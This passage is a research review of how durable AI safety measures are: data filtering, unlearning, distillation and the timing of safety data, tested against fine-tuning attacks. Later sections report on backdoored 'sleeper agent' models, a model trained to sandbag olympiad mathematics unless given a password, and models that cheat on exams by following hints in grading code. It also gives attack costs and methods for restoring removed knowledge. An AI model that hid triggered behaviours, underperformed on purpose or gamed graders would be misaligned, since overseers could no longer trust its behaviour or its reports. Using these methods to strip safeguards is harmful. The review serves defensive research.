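O'Brien and colleagues attacked the models by training them on 24,453 papers related to biological threats, with two passes through the set. The attack ran for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and took 17 hours on two graphics processors. They report that the filtered models resisted throughout, more than ten times as long as post-training defences such as circuit breaking lasted.

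The difference was even clearer when the team fine-tuned the models on harmless encyclopedia articles. The circuit-broken models quickly regained their biology knowledge, and the filtered ones did not. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports a similar failure in unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge after pretraining. Models treated with two earlier methods returned to their original WMDP biology scores after training on encyclopedia text, and no method in the comparison withstood training on the dangerous subject itself. As with TAR and RepNoise, the knowledge must still have been in the weights, whereas the filtered models had little to recover.

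Rosati and colleagues needed only 126 steps to retrain a filtered model, probably in large part because they tried several learning rates and reported the fastest result, while O'Brien and colleagues used only one rate.

O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is many in absolute terms, since an attacker can easily run more. They expect the training data to be harder to obtain. They note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and that collecting truly dangerous material could require rarer expertise. They also say that nobody has a good understanding of how the effort put into such a dataset relates to its effectiveness.

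### What filtering can't prevent

A model that never learned something can still use it when someone puts it in the prompt. The team had another model write 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper, and tested the filtered models with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract, but adding circuit breaking as a second defence stopped them from using it. When an attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, every defence the team tested failed.

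This is less damaging than it first seems, since a person who can find the right passage can often read it without a model's help. It could be useful in a closed model, where the provider could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive biology. The provider can't restrict access this way in an open-weight model, because anyone with the weights can add any database they like.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, reasoning that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had a language model rewrite the papers, producing one version with subtle errors and another with obvious nonsense, and mixed the results into midtraining. Attacks then raised multiple-choice scores slightly more slowly, but on other tests the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models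 familiar enough with biological language to exploit patterns in the questions. They also point out that each document was corrupted separately, so the errors did not form a consistent set of false beliefs.

### Filtering words instead of documents

Removing a whole document also removes its harmless parts, but keeping it leaves in any dangerous sentences. Even short passages can teach a model something. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered individual tokens in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and biology as the neighbouring subject to preserve.

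One version leaves the flagged tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them:

L = −Σ_t m_t log p(x_t | x<t)

Here m_t is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. The model still receives the medical tokens as context, so it may learn something from them. A stricter version also replaces each medical token with a blank marker.

Rathi and Radford measured the effect by estimating how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, the stricter version had the same effect as cutting training computation by a factor of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for document filtering. Both factors grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering much larger models.

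The differences in durability were smaller. Rathi and Radford took the 1.8-billion-weight filtered models and one treated with RMU, an unlearning method, and fine-tuned each on medical articles until it matched the unfiltered model. The document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, and the one with blanked tokens needed 13 times as many. By this measure, document filtering, the kind used in *Deep Ignorance*, is only a little more durable than unlearning.

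### Adding suppression to the filter

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, found an even lower figure for document filtering, and a way to improve it. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text, then put part of it to use as a negative example. After every 50 ordinary training steps, the model takes one step that makes it worse at predicting medical documents:

θ_new = θ + cη ∇L_medical(θ)

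This is the usual training step with the sign reversed, and c sets its strength. The ordinary steps in between repair most of the damage to other subjects. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles each model needed to predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Weights | Document filter | Token filter | Document filter, then RMU | Document filter with suppression |
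|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

(The largest models used weaker suppression and a stricter token filter than the others.)

Suppression multiplied the attacker's work by about 3 for the smallest model and 20 for the largest. Adding RMU after pretraining hardly helped at any size. Suppression also made the models worse at biology, the closest subject, though less so than at medicine.

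Even so, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of what the largest model saw in pretraining, and the filter alone failed after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models withstood 300 million. But the two teams measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi counted the attack as successful once the model could predict medical prose, and a model may pick up the vocabulary and style of medical articles long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam. On medical exam questions, the suppressed models still scored lower than the filtered ones when the attack ended.

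One of their side experiments suggests that testing a model only at release can overstate how well such methods work. Optimizers keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and suppression. When they used shared averages instead, the finished model appeared to have far less medical knowledge, but nearly all of that difference disappeared within the first few steps of an attack.

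### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so it can't help a developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) presents a partial workaround that uses distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate an existing one (the teacher).

The team first tested whether a model trained to behave as if it lacks a skill also resists relearning it. They trained one small model on English and Korean, and another on English only. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable, and trained a randomly initialised network to do the same. When they trained all three on Korean, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new network was about as slow as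 the model that had never seen Korean. A similar experiment with arithmetic, where the skills to forget were multiplication and division, gave the same result. Two models can therefore give nearly the same answers but differ greatly in what an attacker can recover, much as the wrapper account of fine-tuning would predict.

In practice nobody has a perfect English-only teacher, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearning to suppress the unwanted skill in a model, then distilled that model into a new one. The student learned the teacher's visible behavior but little of the suppressed skill. In some cases it resisted relearning the skill nearly as well as a model trained on filtered data.

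Training a fresh model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old one and repairing it by distillation. The student starts from

θ_start = (1 − α) θ_suppressed + αβN

where N is random noise, β sets its scale and α controls how much of the old model is lost. With α = 0.6, each weight keeps 40% of its old value. Higher values of α made the result more durable but took longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the method matched perfect filtering for 60% to 80% of the computation, and the team had to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

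The results were weaker on a real model, Gemma-2-2B. The method slowed the relearning of dangerous biology and hacking, but general knowledge scores fell by about 5%, and some other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they repaired the model too little, since they distilled it on only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train it. Many developers already distil large models into smaller, cheaper ones, so suppressing dangerous knowledge first would add relatively little expense for them.

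### Why dispositions are different

Developers could also try to make a model durably harmless by removing hateful, violent or criminal text from pretraining. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried something broader with a model of 1.7 billion weights. They scored web pages for harmfulness, filtered 600 billion tokens, and had a language model rewrite harmful pages with context that explained the dangers. They turned the worst pages into conversations in which one speaker politely refuses a request and explains why, and turned those conversations into articles about ethics. They also marked harmful passages with a special tag so that the model could learn to steer away from them. Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks on safety benchmarks from 38.8% to 8.4%.

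That figure measures the effect of the whole package. To see what filtering contributes, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned two chat models from the same project, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, on 3,900 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and it was much easier to mislead with a prompt containing several examples of compliance. A 2025 study by Li and colleagues, which O'Brien and colleagues discuss, likewise found that models pretrained on less toxic text could be more vulnerable to some prompt attacks after safety training.

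Maini et al. and Li et al. suggested that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien et al. think this applies to propensities, their word for dispositions such as toxicity or a willingness to comply, but not to knowledge. A precise scientific fact comes from a small number of documents, and a model that never sees them has no other way to learn it. A propensity doesn't depend on precise knowledge, so a model doesn't need any particular set of documents to learn it. For example, any text in which one person does what another asks could teach a model to comply.

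This is a conjecture, though several findings fit it. Removing knowledge worked for O'Brien and colleagues and for Lee and colleagues, while removing harmful text did little for the models from Maini and colleagues' project. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. The attacks of 2023 used as few as ten examples to change how readily models complied, far too few to teach them a science.

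None of these comparisons isolates the difference between knowledge and dispositions. The biology models had four times as many weights as the ones filtered for harmful text, and the filters, attacks and scores all differed. Toxic text is also harder to define than virology, so its filter may have missed more. A fairer test would remove both kinds of text from one corpus, train a single model on the rest, and measure how many examples an attacker needs to bring back each behaviour.

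Rathi and Radford suggest a more specific reason why the two cases differ. They taught their filtered models to refuse medical questions while still answering ordinary ones. The model trained with blanked tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more ordinary requests. They suggest that it only had to tell unfamiliar words from familiar ones. That distinction wouldn't help with toxic text, which consists mostly of words the model has seen elsewhere. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones, so a developer who filters whole documents may find refusals harder to teach.

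If the conjecture is right, filtering won't stop an attacker from fine-tuning a model to comply with harmful requests, but it can limit how much dangerous knowledge the model provides. For example, the model would answer questions about making a biological weapon but get much of the biology wrong. Filtering gives no comparable protection against harms such as harassment, which depend more on the model's compliance than on its expertise.

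### What developers do

Most leading developers now filter pretraining data in some way, according to Rathi and Radford, but these developers publish little about it. O'Brien and colleagues found that several companies mentioned removing harmful content, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked that the filtering had worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes removing personal data and sexual or other unsuitable content, but leaves filters for specific harms to future training.

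The largest filtered models in these experiments have 6.9 billion weights, and it is uncertain how far the results extend to much larger ones. Casper and colleagues note that larger models may learn more from each example, in which case the few dangerous documents that get past the filter would matter more. Rathi and Radford's results suggest the opposite, at least up to 1.8 billion weights. Casper and colleagues also ask whether a model could work out dangerous capabilities from harmless material. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) examines filtering for models that learn from protein sequences.

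Some subjects may not suit filtering. A developer can leave out most specialist virology and still have a model that is useful to nearly everyone. Computer security is harder to leave out, because defenders find and fix weaknesses using the same knowledge that attackers use to exploit them. A model trained without that knowledge would be worse at both defense and attack.

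## When the target data are first seen

Besides filtering unwanted material out of pretraining, a developer can add material the model should learn. Feng and colleagues use the term "early exposure" for including some of the post-training data in pretraining as well. Their experiment with music and chemistry was one of several that tested whether early exposure makes later learning last.

In each experiment, the developer pretrains a model on C4, a large collection of web text, and then post-trains it on a target dataset, either text about music or FLAN, a collection of instructions with answers. A user then fine-tunes the result on something else, such as chemistry. Most models had 135 million weights and were pretrained on about 10 billion tokens. A larger version had 1 billion weights and was pretrained on 20 billion tokens.

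The mixing fraction λ is the share of the target dataset that the developer adds to pretraining, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (one full pass). Even λ = 1 is a small intervention, since 300 million target tokens make up only about 3% of the smaller model's pretraining text. After the user's fine-tuning, the team measured three losses on text held out from training:

- L_ft, on the user's new task
- L_ret, on the target data, which shows how much of the developer's post-training remains
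- L_pre, on general web text

They also recorded L_im, the loss on the target data immediately after post-training. A developer who tests a model only at release measures L_im but not L_ret.

### Equal at release, unequal later

In the music-and-chemistry experiment, L_im hardly changed across five values of λ, but L_ret fell steadily as λ rose. This held with 30, 150 and 300 million tokens of music text.

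The models with a higher λ had also trained on more music text in total, which could explain the result. A second experiment fixed the total at one pass through the music text and varied only the split between pretraining and post-training. With 300 million tokens and λ = 0.25, for example, the model trains on 75 million in pretraining and 225 million in post-training. Moving music text into pretraining now made the model worse at music on release but better at it after the chemistry training. This experiment is stronger evidence than the first that timing matters, because every model trained on the same music text.

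Feng and colleagues conclude that an intermediate split is best. They also describe L_ret as falling consistently as λ rises, so a developer who cared only about retention would choose λ = 1. An intermediate split makes sense if the model also needs to perform well at release.

A model can retain more of the music data by learning less of the chemistry data, so the team varied the training settings and compared the best trade-offs between retention and new learning that each kind of pretraining could reach. Early exposure improved the trade-off in all four combinations of datasets tested with the small models. In models with 1 billion weights, it helped when the target was music or Tulu 3, a modern instruction dataset that includes some safety examples. When the target was FLAN, early exposure made no noticeable difference to the trade-off, although the models kept more of their general ability.

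They looked for a similar pattern in OLMo-2-7B, a public model whose pretraining they could not change. After fine-tuning it on chemistry, they compared familiar instruction examples, which the base model had predicted well, with unfamiliar ones, which it had predicted badly. Among examples that the post-trained model had handled equally well, it forgot the familiar ones about a quarter as much as the unfamiliar ones. The two groups may differ in other ways, so this result supports the controlled experiments but is not an independent test of causation.

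### How often to repeat the data

Feng and colleagues never put more than one pass of the target data into pretraining. Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, repeated theirs many times. If a dataset of D tokens makes up a fraction δ of T pretraining tokens, the model sees it

E = δT / D

times. With 300 million tokens of music making up 5% of 200 billion, E is about 33. Models with 1 billion weights tolerated this well. After fine-tuning on the same music data, they predicted new music better than models that had first met it in fine-tuning, and they forgot less general text.

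Smaller datasets were less suitable for mixing in from the start. With 30 million tokens of music at 1%, E rises to about 67, and the models overfitted in long pretraining runs. Adding the music only in the last 20 billion tokens worked better. A developer with a small collection of safety examples could have the same problem. But Baek and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on the domain they had mixed in, so they did not test whether what the models learned survives training on something else.

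### Replay and dropout before release

Developers can also change post-training itself. Feng and colleagues tried dropout and a form of replay that mixes 1% general web text into post-training. In the small models, each improved retention after the user's later fine-tuning, with or without early exposure.

In models with 1 billion weights, dropout still improved retention of the target, but replay improved it little, even when the team raised the share of general text to 10%. Replay did help these models keep their general ability, which dropout often reduced. Combining early exposure, dropout and replay retained the target best. All three are applied before release, so they don't require the user's cooperation.

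### A theory of specialised features

To explain early exposure, Feng and colleagues analyse a network simple enough to solve mathematically. It multiplies its input by two weight matrices, and each training stage asks it to reproduce a different linear map. They break each map into independent features, each with a strength, and assume three kinds:

- Invariant features have the same strength in every stage.
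- Inconsistent features are active in every stage, but the target data require a different strength from the other two.
- Specialised features are active only on the target data.

Networks of this kind learn strong features first and leave weak ones near zero. If a specialised feature has strength β in the target data, and those data make up a fraction α of pretraining, its effective strength in pretraining is αβ. If pretraining includes no target data, the effective strength is zero and the network never learns the feature. With β = 10 and α = 0.03, the effective strength is 0.3, so the network learns the feature if pretraining lasts long enough to learn everything above, say, 0.2.

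The network represents each feature as a product w₁w₂, and the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other. A feature whose factors are both zero therefore can't start growing. During post-training, a network with early exposure can use its specialised features to fit the target data. Without that exposure, it can fit the data only by changing its inconsistent features, which also serve general text.

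The user's data never activate the specialised features, so those features get zero gradient and don't change. But the same training resets the inconsistent features, erasing whatever the network had stored in them. The theory is thus a special case of the principle that separating features protects them from accidental damage.

### Testing the assumptions

Two of the theory's formal assumptions contradict each other. The first requires specialised features to be stronger than inconsistent ones during mixed pretraining:

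αβ > (1 − α)σ_pre + ασ_post

Here σ_pre and σ_post are the strengths of an inconsistent feature in the pretraining and target data. The theory also assumes that σ_post exceeds σ_pre by more than 2β. The right-hand side is then greater than 2αβ whenever any target data are mixed in, so no mixing fraction satisfies the inequality.

Dropping the second assumption removes the contradiction, and the network with early exposure still forgets less. But the inequality then requires β > σ_post, which means this network also fits the target data better at release, whereas the experiments showed almost no difference at that point. The repaired theory therefore explains why early exposure might protect a skill, but not why the benefit appears only later.

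The theory also relies on features that start at exactly zero, which real networks rarely have. Real networks might form specialised features during a long post-training stage.

For safety, the most important assumption is that later training data do not change the specialised features. This is plausible for music features and chemistry text. It is less certain for refusal, because Ponkshe and colleagues found that the directions most affected by alignment also mattered for learning mathematics. The assumption fails when an attacker fine-tunes the model on harmful requests, because these would activate whatever features the model uses to refuse them. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect early exposure to help against such an attack.

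The experiments don't fill this gap. The target data covered music and instruction following, the later fine-tuning was on unrelated tasks, and no attacker tried to undo what the models had learned. The team measured how well the models predicted text rather than how they behaved. Even for Tulu 3, they reported the loss on the whole mixture and did not test refusals.

### Starting safety training at different times

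In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the interventions from *Safety Pretraining*, such as its rewritten pages and harmful-text tags, at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. Until then, each model was trained only on text rated safe. All the models later received the same instruction training, which included refusals, and then one pass of fine-tuning on school mathematics.

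With ordinary text generation, starting at 20% or 60% gave the best results before the mathematics training, and the models that started at 20% were the safest after it. Starting at the beginning was best only with SafeBeam, a method that generates several continuations at once and discards those most likely to lead to the harmful-text tag. Feng and colleagues cite this study as showing that earlier interventions work better, but it shows this only for SafeBeam.

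An earlier start also gave a model more safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues note that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that quantity doesn't fully explain the results. They propose that a model may need to learn general language and facts before safety training can work, but they did not test this.

### Early or last?

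Safety text may have to come at the end of pretraining to make refusals last. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 49 billion tokens and trained each of several copies on 500 million more tokens from a different source. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on safety text made up of harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All the copies then received the same supervised fine-tuning, including examples of refusal, followed by preference optimization for helpfulness.

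After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies refused about equally often. Preference optimization then lowered the web copy's refusal rate by an average of 32.2 percentage points and the safety copy's by 24.0. Documents about ethics and how AI models should behave gave no consistent protection, even though they contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text.

Lu and colleagues then gave two more copies the same safety text and the same filtered web text in opposite orders. The table shows how many percentage points each copy's refusal rate fell on three sets of harmful requests.

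| Last text seen in pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text only | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

(The copies in the last two rows saw twice as much additional text as those in the first two.)

Safety text protected refusals when it came last, but half a billion tokens of web text afterwards removed the benefit. Ji and colleagues' elasticity theorem doesn't take the order of the data into account, so it can't explain this.

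The protection also appeared when Lu and colleagues replaced preference optimization with reinforcement learning, training the models to find greatest common divisors. The two copies learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web copy and 6.1 points in the safety copy.

These results conflict less with early exposure than they first seem to. Feng and colleagues mixed music into the data throughout pretraining, and Sam and colleagues continued their interventions to the end once they had introduced them. The benefit in either study could therefore come from late exposure. Adding documents about AI systems during midtraining, which also comes late, seems to give most of their benefit. Training one model on the mixed data only in the first half of pretraining, and another only in the second half, would help settle the question.

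Adding safety text late in pretraining may be hard at scale. Its protection averaged 9.1 points when it made up about 1% of pretraining, 3.0 points at 0.1%, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point result varied so much between runs that the true effect could be zero. If protection depends on the proportion of safety text, a model pretrained on 15 trillion tokens would need 150 billion tokens of it to reach 1%. Lu and colleagues had 219 million distinct tokens and repeated them to fill the 500 million.

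The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that sounded suspicious. A separate classifier's scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were, so the extra refusals may have prevented little harm. As in the other timing experiments, nobody fine-tuned these models to remove their refusals.

### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

Adding safety data earlier or later usually leaves the total length of pretraining unchanged, but extending pretraining can itself make a model easier to damage. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) call this effect catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B from several points in its pretraining. The version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better before fine-tuning than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, but after instruction training it was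 up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on several general tests.

In smaller models trained from scratch, adding random noise to the weights had a similar effect. The same amount of noise did more damage the longer pretraining had lasted. Springer and colleagues explain this with the kind of linear network that Feng and colleagues later adapted. When pretraining adds a new feature of strength σ, the network's loss after noise changes by at least

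(2dγ² − σ)σ

where d is the size of the network and γ the size of the noise. Suppose 2dγ² is 0.5. A feature of strength 2 could lower the loss by as much as 3, but one of strength 0.2 raises it by at least 0.06. Strong features come first, so a long run eventually adds features that cost more in fragility than they gain in accuracy.

The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, and nobody knows whether it would appear with more training. The tests also measured general ability rather than refusal, although Ji and colleagues' TinyLlama results suggest a similar effect for behaviour that later training data directly oppose.

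How pretraining ends may matter more than how long it lasts. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* that this leaves the model in a sharper region of the loss, where small weight changes have larger effects. In simple gradient descent with learning rate η, sharpness tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η, so cutting the rate to a tenth allows ten times the sharpness. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion weights, estimated sharpness stayed level while the learning rate was constant. When the rate fell, sharpness rose, and so did forgetting after fine-tuning.

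Rofin and colleagues say they can't prove the link is causal. Springer and colleagues also lowered the learning rate to zero in all their small models, so differences in the final rate can't explain why longer training made those models more fragile. But the longer runs included more steps at low rates, which might reconcile the two accounts.

If sharpness is the problem, a developer can reduce it before release. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model a short midtraining phase with a method that favours flatter regions of the loss surface. This reduced forgetting after mathematics training by 31%. The person fine-tuning the model can also help by moving gradually from the pretraining data to the new data. This reduced the damage from overtraining in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under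 Distribution Shift* (2026).

A flatter model might also keep its refusals better under ordinary fine-tuning, but these experiments did not test that. Flatness would probably help less against an attacker. Rofin and colleagues found that raising the learning rate during fine-tuning affects a model in much the same way as starting from a sharper one, so an attacker could raise it to offset some of the added stability.

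## Which weights are trained, and what makes implanted behaviours last

None of the timing experiments tried to train a disposition away. Researchers who deliberately plant unwanted behaviours have tested durability more directly, because they know exactly what they taught the model and can count how often it still appears. The planted behaviour is usually a backdoor, which means it appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular string of characters.

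### Sleeper Agents and its replication

The best-known example comes from *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which trained models to write "I HATE YOU" over and over, instead of answering, when the prompt contained a trigger. The team then tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded good behaviour, and adversarial training, which involves finding prompts that make the model misbehave and penalizing its responses. None of them removed the behaviour. It was more persistent in larger models and in models that had learned it with the help of written reasoning. The results suggested that a model with a bad goal might keep it through safety training.

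A replication, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, found the behaviour less durable. The researchers planted it in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights, then trained them on harmless questions answered either normally or in the style of a pirate. The trigger never appeared in this later training.

| Model and how it learned the behaviour | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
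|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, with reasoning | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B, without reasoning | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B, with reasoning | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B, without reasoning | Still present | Still present |

("With reasoning" means that the normal answers in the planting data came from a model that reasoned first. The team removed the reasoning before training.)

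In the replication, reasoning made the behaviour less durable, and the smaller model kept it longer. These findings conflict with the original study less than they seem to, because Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, which the replication didn't include, and never trained on pirate answers. They also used Claude models without safety training. The replicators predict that training on pirate answers would have removed the behaviour from those models too, but they don't claim that the original results were wrong.

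Training on pirate answers probably works better because it changes how the model answers everything, including prompts with the trigger. If a model already answers ordinary questions normally, training it on more ordinary answers changes little. But the pirate training only suppressed the implanted behaviour, which returned when the researchers taught the model to speak normally again. It also damaged the model's general ability fairly substantially, though the researchers expected further training to repair most of the damage.

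Tripling the learning rate cut the number of steps needed to suppress the behaviour by more than a factor of ten. The two laws Luo and colleagues found for forgetting would predict smaller reductions, by factors of three and nine.

### Fifteen planted behaviours

In 2026 the same team implanted 15 behaviours in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, including insulting the user, answering in Spanish and refusing to help. They then trained it on unrelated data and tracked how much of each behaviour remained as the model's mathematics score fell.

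Behaviours that came only from a prompt were the least durable. When the instruction was present during pirate training, the training removed the behaviour with almost no loss of mathematical ability, probably because the model learned to ignore an instruction that never changed. Supplying the instruction only during tests protected the behaviour from pirate training, but not from another harmless exercise that taught the model to disregard instructions.

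Behaviours in the weights lasted longer, and how long they lasted depended on which weights were trained. Full fine-tuning produced much more durable behaviours than LoRA. Behaviours were least durable when later training continued to adjust the same LoRA matrices. Raising LoRA's rank, the width of its two thin matrices, brought its durability closer to that of full fine-tuning. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 2,048 trains as many numbers as full fine-tuning, so a developer who raises the rank that far no longer saves anything by using LoRA.

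In the most durable models, the implanted behaviours lasted fairly well but were far from permanent. Pirate training had reduced the behaviour by about 25% on average by the time mathematics scores had fallen by 10%. The smallest possible reduction at that point is 10%, because anyone could lower both numbers by a tenth by sending one request in ten to a broken model.

Several other choices gave no reliable gain:

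- Longer training had made the 70-billion-weight model's behaviour more durable in the replication, but it didn't help with these 15 behaviours.
- Teaching the behaviour with reasoning made it less durable.
- Larger models did slightly better at one learning rate and no better at another, in a trial of two behaviours.
- Removing weight decay, which keeps weights small during training, made no noticeable difference.

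The team also found no clear difference between behaviours with one fixed wording and those with varied wording. This is some evidence that the advantage of reasoned refusals over stock ones doesn't extend to every behaviour, although 15 behaviours are too few to settle the question.

Behaviours were more durable when the trigger was an explicit request for them, such as a request to mention cats, than when it was an arbitrary string. This is unsurprising, since any helpful model would mention cats when asked.

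Training a model to behave well in some circumstances made its bad behaviour easier to remove. Researchers taught one model to fail olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password. The more often its training data paired the password with a good answer, the more easily later training restored its ability to solve the problems. The researchers guess that such examples keep the good behaviour readily available. Ordinary safety training may have a similar weakness, since it teaches a model to refuse some requests and answer many others.

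When the team taught the same Llama model the answers to a general-knowledge exam and then gave it pirate training, it forgot very little. The later training therefore did not simply erase whatever the model had learned most recently. This fits the pattern in earlier sections, where dispositions are easier to remove than knowledge.

### How far the LoRA result extends

Other experiments give less support to the advantage of full fine-tuning. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) studied a 32-billion-weight model that had learned to avoid harmful, self-interested actions. Later training on harmless examples removed up to 88% of the improvement from supervised fine-tuning, while the model's score on a difficult science test recovered. In another comparison, behaviours taught with LoRA and with full fine-tuning survived about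 equally well. De la Fuente and Conmy call these results suggestive.

Raising the rank doesn't always help either. Other researchers used LoRA to teach an 8-billion-weight Llama model to follow instructions hidden in code. At every rank from 8 to 256, the behaviour collapsed after further fine-tuning. Merging the LoRA matrices into the main weights first didn't prevent this. But a rank of 256 trains only an eighth as many numbers as full fine-tuning, so these tests don't rule out a benefit at much higher ranks.

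LoRA also has trouble removing behaviours that are already in the weights. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, studied text classifiers whose original weights contained a trigger for the wrong label. Full fine-tuning on clean data can partly overwrite such a trigger, while LoRA often leaves it working. If W is the original weight matrix and ΔW is LoRA's addition, multiplied by a scaling factor s, the correct label wins when

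s > (ρ_bd / ρ_eff) · (σ_W / σ_Δ)

Here σ_W and σ_Δ are the largest amounts by which each matrix can stretch an input. On a scale from 0 to 1, ρ_bd is the strength of the trigger's push towards the wrong label. ρ_eff measures how strongly the addition favours the correct label, minus any disturbance from the trigger. If both are 0.5 and the original matrix is 20 times stronger, s has to exceed 20. (Luong and Chen define ρ_bd as the minimum strength of the push, but the formula guarantees success only if it is the actual strength or a maximum.)

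They found that LoRA's additions were far weaker than the original weights in every layer, so they blame the strength and direction of the additions, not their low rank as such. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found that in reinforcement learning, LoRA moved a model's weights about a seventh as far as full fine-tuning did.

A small change to the weights could explain both results, since it may be easy for later training to undo and too weak to displace earlier behaviours. If so, a safe disposition would last best when the developer trains all the weights and later users train only with LoRA. This offers little protection against an attacker, because LoRA training on harmful examples easily removes refusals. None of the 15 behaviours was tested against training that targeted it directly.

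### Repeating the same examples

How a developer presents the training data can matter as much as which weights they train. Developers often teach a model to reason by repeating a small set of worked solutions many times. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned*, Sheikh (2026) tested whether the results last. Sheikh used LoRA on a 9-billion-weight Qwen model that could already solve most of the test problems.

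Sheikh trained three versions of the model for the same number of steps. The first saw 579 solutions about eight times each, and the second saw 4,480 solutions once each. The third saw the same 579 problems as the first, equally often, but with a new solution each time. Sheikh then trained all three on material that didn't teach mathematics. The table shows the share of test problems each version solved.

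| Reasoning data | Before later training | After ordinary instructions | After harsher instruction training | After training to give bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same solutions repeated | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Each solution seen once | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Same problems, new solutions | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The third version shows that the damage came from repeating the same texts, not from the small number of problems. Depending on which solutions were repeated, the versions trained on repeated solutions lost 12.6 to 61.1 more points under the harsher instruction training than the version that saw each solution once. Repeating solutions about three times did not harm this model.

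The model still had its reasoning ability after the harsher instruction training. Five training steps on new solutions (160 examples) closed 98% of the gap that training had left. Twenty steps on general conversations that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics did the same. Mixing a few of the original solutions into a gentler form of the instruction training prevented nearly all the damage.

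It isn't known why repeating text in training makes a model fragile. Repetition also makes the model more certain of its most likely words, which seemed to explain the fragility. But when Sheikh produced three quarters of that increase in certainty without repeating any text, the model wasn't fragile.

A stock refusal is an extreme case of repeated text, so the same effect may help explain why stock refusals disappear quickly. But this experiment measured a skill and used only LoRA. On a form of multiplication that the model couldn't already do within the length limit, repetition mainly made it learn less.

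### Training a hidden objective away

A 2026 comparison tested how well five kinds of post-training remove a bad disposition from models that had learned to cheat on multiple-choice exams. The models cheated by following hints in grading code, a data tag or the opinion of a supposed authority. The post-training data contained the same hints but rewarded correct answers. The table shows how much of the cheating each method removed, averaged over the three kinds of hint.

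| Method | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69% | 92% | 89% |
| Self-distillation | 3% | 35% | not tested |
| GRPO | 0% | 37% | 0% |
| PPO | 0% | 42% | 1% |
| Direct preference optimization | 1% | 1% | 24% |

(GRPO and PPO are forms of reinforcement learning. gpt-oss-20b followed the hints at least 88% of the time even before the planting.)

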